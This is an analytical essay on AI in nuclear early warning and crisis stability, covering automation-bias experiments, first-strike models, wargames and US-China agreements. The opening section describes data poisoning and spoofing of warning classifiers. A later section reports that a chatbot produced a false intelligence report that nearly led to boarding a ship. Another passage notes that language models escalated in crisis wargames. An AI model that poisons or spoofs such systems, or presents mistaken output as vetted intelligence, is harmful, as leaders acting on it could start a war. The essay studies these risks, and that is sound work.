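The Bayes calculation assumes that errors are accidental. But an opponent could cause them deliberately, either to create a false alarm or to hide a real attack. It could manipulate what the sensors detect, alter the data on its way to the command center, or corrupt the examples the software learns from.

A large missile launch is difficult to fake or hide from satellites, because the plume is extremely bright and they may view it from several directions. Radar is easier to disrupt, using jamming or false echoes. An intruder who fed false data into the warning network would not need to tamper with any sensor, and a second matching alarm would then add almost no evidence.

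Machine learning adds further weaknesses. An opponent could design images that a neural network misclassifies. It could also tamper with the network's training examples so that the network learns the wrong pattern, which Horowitz and colleagues call data poisoning. Ordinary testing could miss the resulting error if it appeared only under conditions the opponent had chosen. Restricting access to the data would reduce this risk, but a state's training data has to include foreign missile tests, which other states control.

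A nuclear-armed state would usually have little reason to make an opponent believe it was under attack, because the opponent might retaliate. But Horowitz notes that third parties could also hack or spoof a warning system. A third party might want to draw two other countries into a war.

A state planning a real attack might prefer to cause frequent, harmless false alarms so that crews stop believing alarms. If this raised the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance that a single alarm in the crisis example was real would fall from 9 percent to about 1 percent. A crew that responded sensibly to the higher error rate would also have more reason to doubt a real warning.

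### Experiments on trusting AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Militaries have made both kinds of mistake. In 2003, failures in the automated identification system of US Patriot missile batteries contributed to two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people.

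The opposite happened in 1988, when the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults to test how people use such advice, with about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They first completed five practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right.

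In each of ten further rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

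People with the least background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience, switched their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. By their account, complete beginners tend to be wary of AI, people with slightly more knowledge trust it too much, and people with the most knowledge are better at judging when to use it.

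People were also more likely to follow an adviser that the instructions described as well tested than one described as still in testing. They followed a well-tested human most often, but if testing was incomplete, they preferred the AI. The description of the AI's testing made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general. Evidence of reliability may therefore do little to persuade an officer who already distrusts AI.

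Confidence in their own ability made people rely less on AI. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. The most accurate group switched about 20 percent of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16 percent when it was described as still in testing.

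Changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. In a separate analysis of people who did poorly in practice, those with little AI background introduced errors about as often as they corrected them when they switched answers. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent of switches were corrections. This supports the idea that knowing about AI helps people use it well, though the main statistical model explained only about 2 percent of the variation in switching.

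### How military cadets compared

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured mistakes in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These are percentages of all the trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences in age, sex, AI background and practice scores. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether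 the adviser was human or AI made little difference to them.

This is encouraging evidence that military training can reduce automation bias, but the study does not isolate the effect of training. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, and the statistical adjustment may not fully account for this difference. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

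Kahn and colleagues report that people in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the 702 members of the public should have had about 1,560 AI-advised trials. The analysis includes 1,592, which suggests that trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer were not excluded. If so, people who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it were counted as rejecting correct advice.

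The experiment also leaves out mistakes people make when the software raises no alert. In missile warning, an officer might overlook signs of a real attack because the software had not flagged them. Horowitz describes an older experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick that found this problem in a monitoring task. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to report and followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

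Better software may make people less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors from automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A warning crew whose software correctly rejected thousands of harmless events might reasonably trust it with the next one. But the crew could learn little from that record about how the software would perform in an actual attack.

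The base rate of real threats is also much higher in aircraft identification than in missile warning. If half the aircraft were hostile, an AI that was right 99.9 percent of the time would almost always be right when it identified an enemy, so it would make sense to follow it. If only one event in a million were an attack, nearly every alarm from an equally accurate AI would be false. Crews who practice mainly with simulated attacks could therefore learn to trust alarms too much.

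### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

Horowitz describes three stages in how people come to trust a new technology. In the first, enthusiasm exceeds what the technology can do, and people trust it too much. He considers this the most dangerous stage for nuclear stability. Armed forces might deploy flawed software, and they might also take risks in a crisis because they overestimate their surveillance.

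In the second stage, accidents and disappointments reduce trust while the technology keeps improving, so people trust it less than its performance justifies. For example, a crew might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm, and lose time for checking the evidence. In the third stage, which Horowitz calls calibration, experience brings trust into line with performance.

The model is useful for thinking about changing attitudes, but Horowitz presents it as a concept, not a measured law. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a large cycle of excitement and disappointment. Early accidents can also cause an organization to abandon a technology before it reaches the third stage.

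The survey with Kahn supports only part of Horowitz's model. In the survey, people with the least AI background slightly distrusted AI, those with somewhat more relied on it more, and those with the most used it in a more balanced way. Horowitz's model begins with overtrust and moves to distrust. Both are consistent with the idea that knowledge can reduce overtrust, but the survey compared different people at one time, so it did not test whether organizations pass through the model's three stages in order.

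Trust in nuclear warning software is especially hard to calibrate. Crews can learn how well the software handles test launches, wildfires and space rockets, but they never find out how well it recognizes a real nuclear attack. An update can also change the software's error rates, so trust based on the old version may no longer be justified. The president or another leader may have even less experience with the system than the crew does.

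Horowitz recommends training everyone who uses the software, from warning operators to senior policymakers, in its abilities and limits. He also suggests that trusting the software slightly too little might be useful in missile warning, as a safeguard against automation bias. That makes sense when the software raises an alarm, because most alarms are false. Distrust would be less helpful when the software correctly identifies an alarm as false, so the right amount of doubt depends on what the software reports.

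### The false report about a Chinese ship

According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an analyst had used AI to produce the intelligence report. Armed US personnel were getting ready to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

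The error began with a question about the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence related to the manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report.

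The second step helped the error spread because the report's familiar format gave readers little reason to doubt that an analyst had checked its sources. Each office that passed the report on could have made it seem better established, but the repetition added no evidence because every copy depended on the same mistaken answer. Sensors with shared errors present a similar problem.

CNN based its account on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Boarding the ship could have caused a serious confrontation, but nobody knows how China would have responded. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. Other coverage, such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), relies on CNN's reporting without independently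 confirming it.

The incident involved a chatbot that produced text, not a missile-warning classifier trained on infrared images, and no satellite or radar reported an attack. It is therefore little evidence of how often such a classifier would raise a false alarm. It is better evidence of what people do after a machine makes a mistake. A missile alert could also lose important details as it moved up the chain of command, especially if leaders received only a confidence level and were not told that two matching detections came from the same software.

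CNN reported that US military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking AI-generated information. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible military use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). More staff might not have caught this error, but they could help set common rules for labeling AI-generated reports and preserving the evidence behind them.

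Officials found the mistake by going back to the original intelligence, much as officers in 1979 checked the satellites and radars directly. They did this while forces were still preparing to board the ship. In a nuclear attack, US warning teams would have to state their confidence within minutes of launch, before the ground radars could detect anything.

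## What these systems do to a crisis

A confrontation between nuclear powers can become dangerous without any sensor error, because each government may fear that the other is about to attack even if neither wants war. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, analyzed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

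### The fear of being struck first

Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. The danger comes from the advantage of shooting first. If both men were sure of living long enough to fire back accurately, neither would have that advantage.

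A simple model describes the nuclear version. Let *L1* be the harm a country expects if it strikes first, mostly from retaliation with the opponent's surviving weapons. Let *L2* be the harm it expects if the opponent strikes first, and *p* the probability it assigns to an imminent attack. If the country strikes first, its expected harm is *L1* whatever the opponent was planning. If it waits, its expected harm is *pL2*, assuming that waiting does no harm when no attack comes. Striking first therefore looks better when *p* is greater than *L1*/*L2*. Unlike the earlier calculation about launch on warning, this one applies before any sensor has reported an attack.

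Suppose the United States would suffer a loss of 100 if China struck first, and a loss of 80 if it struck first itself, because many Chinese missiles would survive. Striking first looks better only if Washington puts the chance of a Chinese attack above 80 percent. If better tracking let US forces destroy more launchers and cut the loss from striking first, *L1*, to 40, the threshold would fall to 40 percent.

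China could do little to protect itself by striking first, because US submarines would survive. Its *L1* might be 95 and its *L2* 100, which would give it a threshold of 95 percent. But if US tracking improved, a US first strike might also leave China unable to deter further attacks. If that raised *L2* to 125, China's threshold would fall to 76 percent. Better US tracking can therefore make both governments more willing to strike first.

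Schelling found that whether each side's fear feeds the other's depends on how governments respond. Suppose each side will strike first if it sees more than a 40 percent chance of being attacked, and both know that each has a 30 percent chance of attacking anyway, through accident or misjudgment. Neither then has reason to strike. If one side's chance rises to 41 percent, the other side strikes, and the first side, foreseeing this, wants to strike too. The danger jumps instead of growing gradually, so a falling threshold may have no visible effect until it drops below the chance of attack.

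If frightened governments make their warning systems more sensitive, the governments become less likely to miss an attack but more likely to launch one by mistake. That gives their opponents reason to do the same, and a gradual spiral can develop. Suppose each government raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half as much as the other's has risen. If one side's chance first rises by 2 percentage points, its total rise will be about 2.7 points and the other side's about 1.3. If each matches 90 percent of the other's rise, the totals are about 10.5 and 9.5 points. If each more than matches it, the spiral has no natural limit. Schelling also identified a reason for caution, which is that a more alert opponent is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would be worse for the attacker.

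### What the model leaves out

The model offers only two choices, but a government could also disperse its forces, negotiate or fight with conventional weapons. It also assumes that waiting does no harm if no attack comes, which may be untrue for a government that is losing a war. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian et al., 2024) describes 15 wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. Fear of a US first strike was not the main cause, and US diplomacy did more than nuclear threats to dissuade the Chinese teams from using them.

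*L1* is also only an average. Suppose tracking is equally likely to work perfectly, with no retaliation, or to fail completely, with a loss of 80. The average loss is then 40, but a leader who planned for failure would still use a threshold of 80 percent, while an overconfident leader might plan for success.

A leader's estimate of *p* is no more reliable, and it can be high. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) cites a report that US intelligence agencies once put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. This shows that officials do make estimates that high, although this one did not concern a surprise attack on the United States.

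Software can distort the judgment too. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of a US first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggressiveness. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer. Modern software could repeat this error if its training data reflected similar suspicion.

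### The minutes available to decide

Once missiles are in the air, a leader's time to decide is their flight time minus two delays: the time it takes to detect the attack, assess it and brief the leader, and the time it takes to send an order and launch.

In Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, the briefing on options begins at about minute 9, the first warheads explode as early as minute 27, and launching can take 10 minutes after the decision. That leaves 8 minutes for the briefing and the decision. The table shows how this time changes if software saves two minutes before the briefing, with every other delay the same unless stated.

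| Case | Deadline for missiles to be launched | Minutes to detect, assess and brief | Minutes to send the order and launch | Minutes left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | Minute 27 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Intercontinental missile, faster software | Minute 27 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Intercontinental missile, faster software and an earlier deadline | Minute 25 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Submarine missile with a 15-minute flight | Minute 15 | 9 | 10 | None (4 short) |
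| Submarine missile, faster software | Minute 15 | 7 | 10 | None (2 short) |

Faster detection gives the leader more time only if planners keep the same launch deadline. They might instead require missiles to launch two minutes sooner, as a margin against delays or an early strike on the silos. An opponent could also eliminate the gain by deploying missiles with shorter flight times.

A perfect machine-learning classifier would save only about three minutes at this stage, because satellites detect the launch at about minute 1 and warning teams state their confidence by minute 4. Most of the remaining delay comes from reaching the president and explaining the options. Against a submarine attack, even an instant assessment would leave no time to decide unless those steps or the retaliatory launch also became faster.

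A few minutes could still matter. Horowitz suggests that earlier detection could let leaders rely less on rapid, intuitive judgment and more on slower, deliberate thought, a distinction drawn by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, similarly argues that leaders could use the time to calm the crisis. But ground radars would not yet have confirmed anything during those added minutes, so the leader would have only infrared evidence.

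For China, faster warning could have the opposite effect. A government that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating can take hours or even days to decide. If its warning becomes fast enough for launch on warning, as the Pentagon's estimates of Chinese detection times suggest, the leader gains an option that expires within minutes. The extra speed helps only if the leader can let that deadline pass and still retaliate.

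### A confrontation over Taiwan

A Hoover Institution simulation brief (2023) describes a fictional crisis that begins with large Chinese air incursions near Taiwan. In the version used by *Human vs. Machine* (2024), the United States announces advanced anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles for Taiwan. China responds with major exercises that include its missile forces, and Chinese ships shadow a US carrier group. The continuation below is hypothetical, but each step would have a plausible defensive reason.

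China first moves its mobile launchers out of their bases. If the launchers stay hidden, a US first strike becomes less attractive because more missiles would survive it. But American analysts cannot be sure whether China is protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them. Some launchers carry the DF-26, which can take either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The launchers are easiest to hit before they scatter, which gives US planners who fear an attack a reason to act quickly.

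The United States then uses more drones and satellites to watch the Chinese coast and interior, because its commanders want to protect ships from conventional missiles. Chinese officers have read for years that AI could find their nuclear launchers, and they may conclude that the United States has started looking for them.

National security professionals made much the same choice in a fictional crisis described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. They wanted more surveillance to learn what a rival was doing, even though they recognized that the rival's AI-assisted warning system might mistake the surveillance for preparation to attack. Some also worried that the rival would feel pressure to deploy forces in response.

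Next, the sensor data becomes ambiguous. Suppose US software has been following 40 launchers and loses 10 within an hour. Those 10 may have entered tunnels, changed their disguises or moved to launch positions. At about the same time, a Chinese satellite registers a hot spot in the Pacific where US submarines might patrol. In peacetime, officers in both countries would probably wait for more evidence. In a crisis, they have more reason to take a single alarm seriously, though it could still easily be false.

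Fighting then breaks out at sea, and both sides attack the sensors that guide the other's weapons.

### Sensors that serve two missions

The US infrared satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles fired at American ships and bases. China's large radars could also help track both kinds of missile. Each side therefore has a reason to destroy the other's sensors in a conventional war. But a government planning a nuclear first strike would also want to destroy them, and the victim would have little time to work out which kind of attack had begun. Specialists call this mixing of conventional and nuclear systems entanglement.

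A strike on these sensors would raise the victim's estimate of *p*, say from 10 to 45 percent. A US president with a threshold of 80 percent would still have reason to wait. But if advisers had promised that tracking would halve the damage, lowering the threshold to 40 percent, the president would not. In this example, neither the improved tracking nor the loss of the sensors would be enough on its own to push *p* above the threshold.

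The damage would also make later evidence harder to interpret. Destroyed radars could not confirm a satellite alarm, and the lack of a radar detection would no longer be reassuring, because those radars would detect nothing whether or not missiles were coming. Software might keep producing confident estimates from the remaining data unless its designers had trained it to recognize the loss. In the CSIS games, some players worried that cutting a rival's communications would make bad algorithms worse by leaving them with outdated information.

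Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that AI-planned strikes on nuclear-related infrastructure could provoke nuclear retaliation, and writes that India attacked such infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so attacks of this kind do not always lead to nuclear war. But one case is weak evidence of how dangerous they are, particularly since that war lasted only a few days.

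The planned US network of hundreds of low-orbit satellites could reduce this risk, because losing a few would not blind the country. CNAS (2025) recommends using AI to strengthen space and cyber defenses, so that an opponent would gain less from an attack.

### When AI calms a crisis and when it makes one worse

The argument that AI is stabilizing rests mainly on better warning. Better software could reject more false alarms, give leaders more time and make a surprise attack harder to carry out. CSIS adds that software trained on past military movements would seldom predict war, because wars are rare. That would be reassuring during an exercise, but it could also lead the software to miss a real attack.

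A rival that trusts its early-warning system also has less reason to attack out of fear. Schelling showed that a government may therefore be safer if it visibly reduces its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even pays to improve its rival's alert system.

Schelling also cautioned that better warning is not always stabilizing, because governments can adjust how they use it. Suppose an old system can be set to catch 90 percent of attacks with one false alarm a year, or 99 percent with ten. New software can catch 90 percent with one false alarm every two years, or 99 percent with two a year. The software is better at both settings. But a government that had rejected the higher setting because of ten false alarms a year might accept it with two, and would then have twice as many as before.

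AI might destabilize a crisis by helping one country find another's nuclear forces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could threaten an opponent's ability to retaliate and tempt the leading country to strike first. Such a strike is unlikely to succeed completely, but an opponent that believed it could might still disperse its missiles early or prepare to launch them on warning.

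AI could also affect nuclear decisions through conventional war. Horowitz explains that governments may fear losing a fast, AI-driven war before they have time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning or give officers advance permission to fire. But he also notes that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and short deadlines, which is a reason to doubt this.

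Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, considers AI decision aids fundamentally destabilizing if they replace human empathy, creativity and intuition. He worries that leaders will act confidently when they should be cautious. Kimball similarly worries that commanders under pressure will choose from a list of options generated by software and overlook a less obvious way out. These arguments are more persuasive about software that recommends a response than about a classifier that identifies a rocket plume, though a leader might see the output of both on the same screen.

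Which case holds depends mostly on whether nuclear forces would survive an attack. A government that expects enough of its weapons to survive can treat faster warning as extra time and ignore a doubtful alarm. One that expects to lose them will treat the same warning as the time it has left to fire. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared how the United States and the Soviet Union would each fare by striking first or by waiting. It found no undue instability at the time, but concluded that simply cutting the number of weapons could increase instability, because the types of weapons and how they were based mattered more. In Schelling's example, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of survival.

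A classifier's effect also depends on the procedures around it, since the same classifier can prompt commanders either to check other evidence or to launch faster. It needs working sensors too, so software that performs well at the start of a crisis may become unreliable once satellites and radars are attacked.

China's hidden mobile launchers allow its leaders to wait, while its silos at known locations give them a reason to fire quickly. Warning software would probably be more stabilizing if China relied on the launchers for retaliation and treated the silos as expendable. American software that tracked the launchers would undermine that arrangement, even if it worked only well enough to frighten China's leaders.

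### Threats backed by automatic launch

A government might also want its opponent to fear that it could lose control. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. An opponent may not believe a leader who threatens a nuclear war that would also destroy the leader's own country, but the threat becomes more believable if the war could start without a human deciding to start it. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating the launch decision has this effect.

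In one study, researchers asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read that President Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions Putin would make the final decision to launch, while in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early warning system detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

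Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the public, in September 2023 and February 2024, and on members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Members of the public each read one of the two nuclear threats, while the MPs read both in random order. The second and third runs dropped a sentence stating outright that a computer would make the final decision, which made the two threats more alike. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

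| Participants | Believed chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing the line | Believed chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12 percentage points higher | Lower | 13 percentage points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (39 percent for both) | 9 percentage points lower | No significant difference (28 percent against 26) |

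The results give some support to the idea that automation can make a threat more effective, but they do not show consistently how it does so. The public thought the automated threat was more likely to end in nuclear use. The MPs did not think so, but they were still less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates because the technology was unfamiliar, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

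In the first experiment, 56 percent of people thought Russian nuclear use likely after an explicit nuclear threat, compared with 35 percent after the vague warning. Explicit threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a government that gained leverage through such threats could face a better-armed opponent later.

The study provides little direct evidence about warning software. The imaginary AI relied on early warning data, but the experiment varied who controlled the launch, not how fast or accurate the warning was. Schwartz and Horowitz leave early warning and targeting to future research. They also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was switched on. Neither Washington nor Beijing could easily confirm this about the other's software. A country might still try to gain leverage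 by appearing ready to launch on the first alarm, but no one has tested whether Americans or Chinese would give in.

### What wargames can show

The CSIS study comes closest to testing how uncertainty about a rival's AI affects a crisis. In 2023 its researchers ran two exercises with 29 players, all of whom had at least 10 years of national security experience. The players advised a fictional country, Green State, in a confrontation with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival threatening Green State's ally. Both countries could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The researchers randomly divided the players into a group that knew how much AI Purple State used and a group that did not.

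Purple State's moves were scripted and became more aggressive in each of three rounds. Purple State began with a diplomatic crisis, then attacked two bases in the allied country. In the last round, it launched widespread conventional strikes, hitting Green State's intelligence satellites and major early warning radars, and hinted that it might use nuclear weapons.

Knowing about Purple State's AI made no statistically significant difference to the players' overall strategy or their estimates of nuclear risk. In the first round, though, players who did not know about it tended to choose stronger signals to test their rival. About 60 percent of their choices were of medium strength, compared with 36 percent in the informed group. In the final round, the uninformed players also favored a more aggressive conventional response, and that difference was statistically significant. Neither group used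 nuclear weapons, even after losing warning radars.

CSIS interprets the results as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but 29 players are too few to support that conclusion. With about 15 players in each group, an experiment would usually miss a real difference even if the true rates were 30 and 60 percent. The game also compared known AI with unknown AI, rather than AI with no AI, and CSIS itself recommends more participants, more levels of AI and more players from outside the United States. The finding about conventional escalation deserves more attention because it fits the secrecy around US and Chinese systems, but it also needs to be replicated.

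Schwartz and Horowitz describe more worrying results from a game about command networks, which Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics from several countries. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in a rival's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Being able to disable a rival's command system resembles being able to find its launchers, since either might persuade a leader that a first strike could succeed. However, these figures do not show how much of the danger the cyber ability caused, because they do not include the launch rate for groups without it.

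Games set in the Taiwan Strait are more realistic about politics but mostly test something other than warning. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), the journalist Joshua Keating describes playing a Chinese general in a Hoover Institution game in which an AI-enabled defensive system made the crisis escalate out of control. This was scripted, so the game could show how people respond to such an event but not how likely it is. The Heritage Foundation's exercise, described in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026), introduced nuclear weapons three weeks into a war set in 2030. It concerned the balance of shorter-range nuclear weapons, and an advantage in them limited the opponent's options. In July 2026, members of Congress played a Taiwan game about AI-backed cyberattacks on US infrastructure (*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*,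 Defense One, 2026).

Other researchers have had language models play crisis wargames. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan game held in December 2023 in which the human team kept escalating while the AI played defensively. AI players have escalated in other games. League and Dawson ran one and concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody yet knows why. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) used a US-China crisis to measure how much models' answers vary. The Heritage Foundation (2026) has used GPT-5.1 to simulate variations on its Taiwan exercise. These studies are relevant to chatbots that advise leaders, but they do not test classifiers that look for missile plumes.

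Several of the games also share a scenario. The National Security Institute adapted its game from one developed at Stanford University, where the Hoover Institution is based. Both language-model studies set in 2026 use nearly the same story as Hoover's brief. Similar results from these games would be weaker evidence than similar results from unrelated ones.

Shanahan points out that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, but still considers wargames crucial. A more direct test of warning software would give players an alarm and a few minutes to respond, and vary what they knew about the software's error rate. It could also vary how many of their missiles they expected to survive an attack, since that should determine whether they use the minutes to check the alarm or launch.

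## Agreements that could change what each side expects

If each government adopts risky uses of AI partly because it expects the other to, a believable promise of restraint could change what both do. The United States and China have made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons, but most concern the decision to launch. They contain little about early warning and do not limit the use of AI to find nuclear forces.

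### What existing promises cover

| Commitment | Decision to launch | Early warning | Tracking nuclear forces | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | None |
| US pledge of human control, 2022 | Covered | Probably covered | Human involvement, but no limit on tracking | None |
| US defense law for fiscal year 2025 | Covered | Not directly covered | Not covered | Statement of policy |
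| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered | None |

The Biden-Xi statement allows a classifier to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a leader gives the order. According to the US account of the meeting, the two presidents also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently, but this did not rule out any particular use.

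In the broader 2022 pledge, made in a UN working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. A missile alert clearly informs such a decision. But the pledge does not define "critical" or "involvement", so giving an officer 30 seconds to approve a classifier's output might satisfy it. It would also allow software to search for Chinese launchers if a person reviewed the results, and that review would not make the launchers any safer. Shanahan points out that the working paper does not mention AI, and that the State Department removed similar wording from its own declaration on military AI before publishing the final version.

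US law also deals mainly with the last steps before a launch. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, such as checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for human action to carry out a president's decision. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have banned federal spending on autonomous systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it, and it would not have restricted the use of AI in warning or tracking either.

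In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by Mexico on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. About 115 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia. The resolution covers early warning to the extent that warning sensors are part of those systems. It calls for human control of the systems but does not call for keeping AI out of them.

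Washington had already promised human control, so its vote was not necessarily a rejection of the principle. A nuclear-armed state might accept the principle but not want other countries to set terms for its command systems, or might think the text neglected AI's benefits for warning. Rules on autonomous weapons in general have wider support. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reports that 163 governments backed a separate resolution, which does not deal with nuclear command.

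### US-China talks as of December 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) reports that the results were modest. The governments had also held arms control talks in November 2023, but Beijing suspended those in July 2024 to protest US arms sales to Taiwan, which shows that disputes unrelated to nuclear weapons can halt nuclear talks.

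China announced a new dialogue on AI after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but Washington had not announced it by the time CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. A few days after the visit, China and Russia issued a joint statement that criticized the Golden Dome missile defense program. The statement warned of "serious negative consequences for international security", according to the South China Morning Post.

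The two governments agreed on more at their Washington summit in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue, which is due to meet next in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Kimball had urged Trump and Xi to start talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems, but the list includes neither.

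The White House calls the AI talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the alert channel. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

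Leaders at the Shenzhen summit on November 19 discussed both AI and nuclear risk, but separately. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia met for more than an hour. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) described the meeting as either a possible turning point or "a quickly forgotten photo op". In the resulting text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI or set a date for the dialogue.

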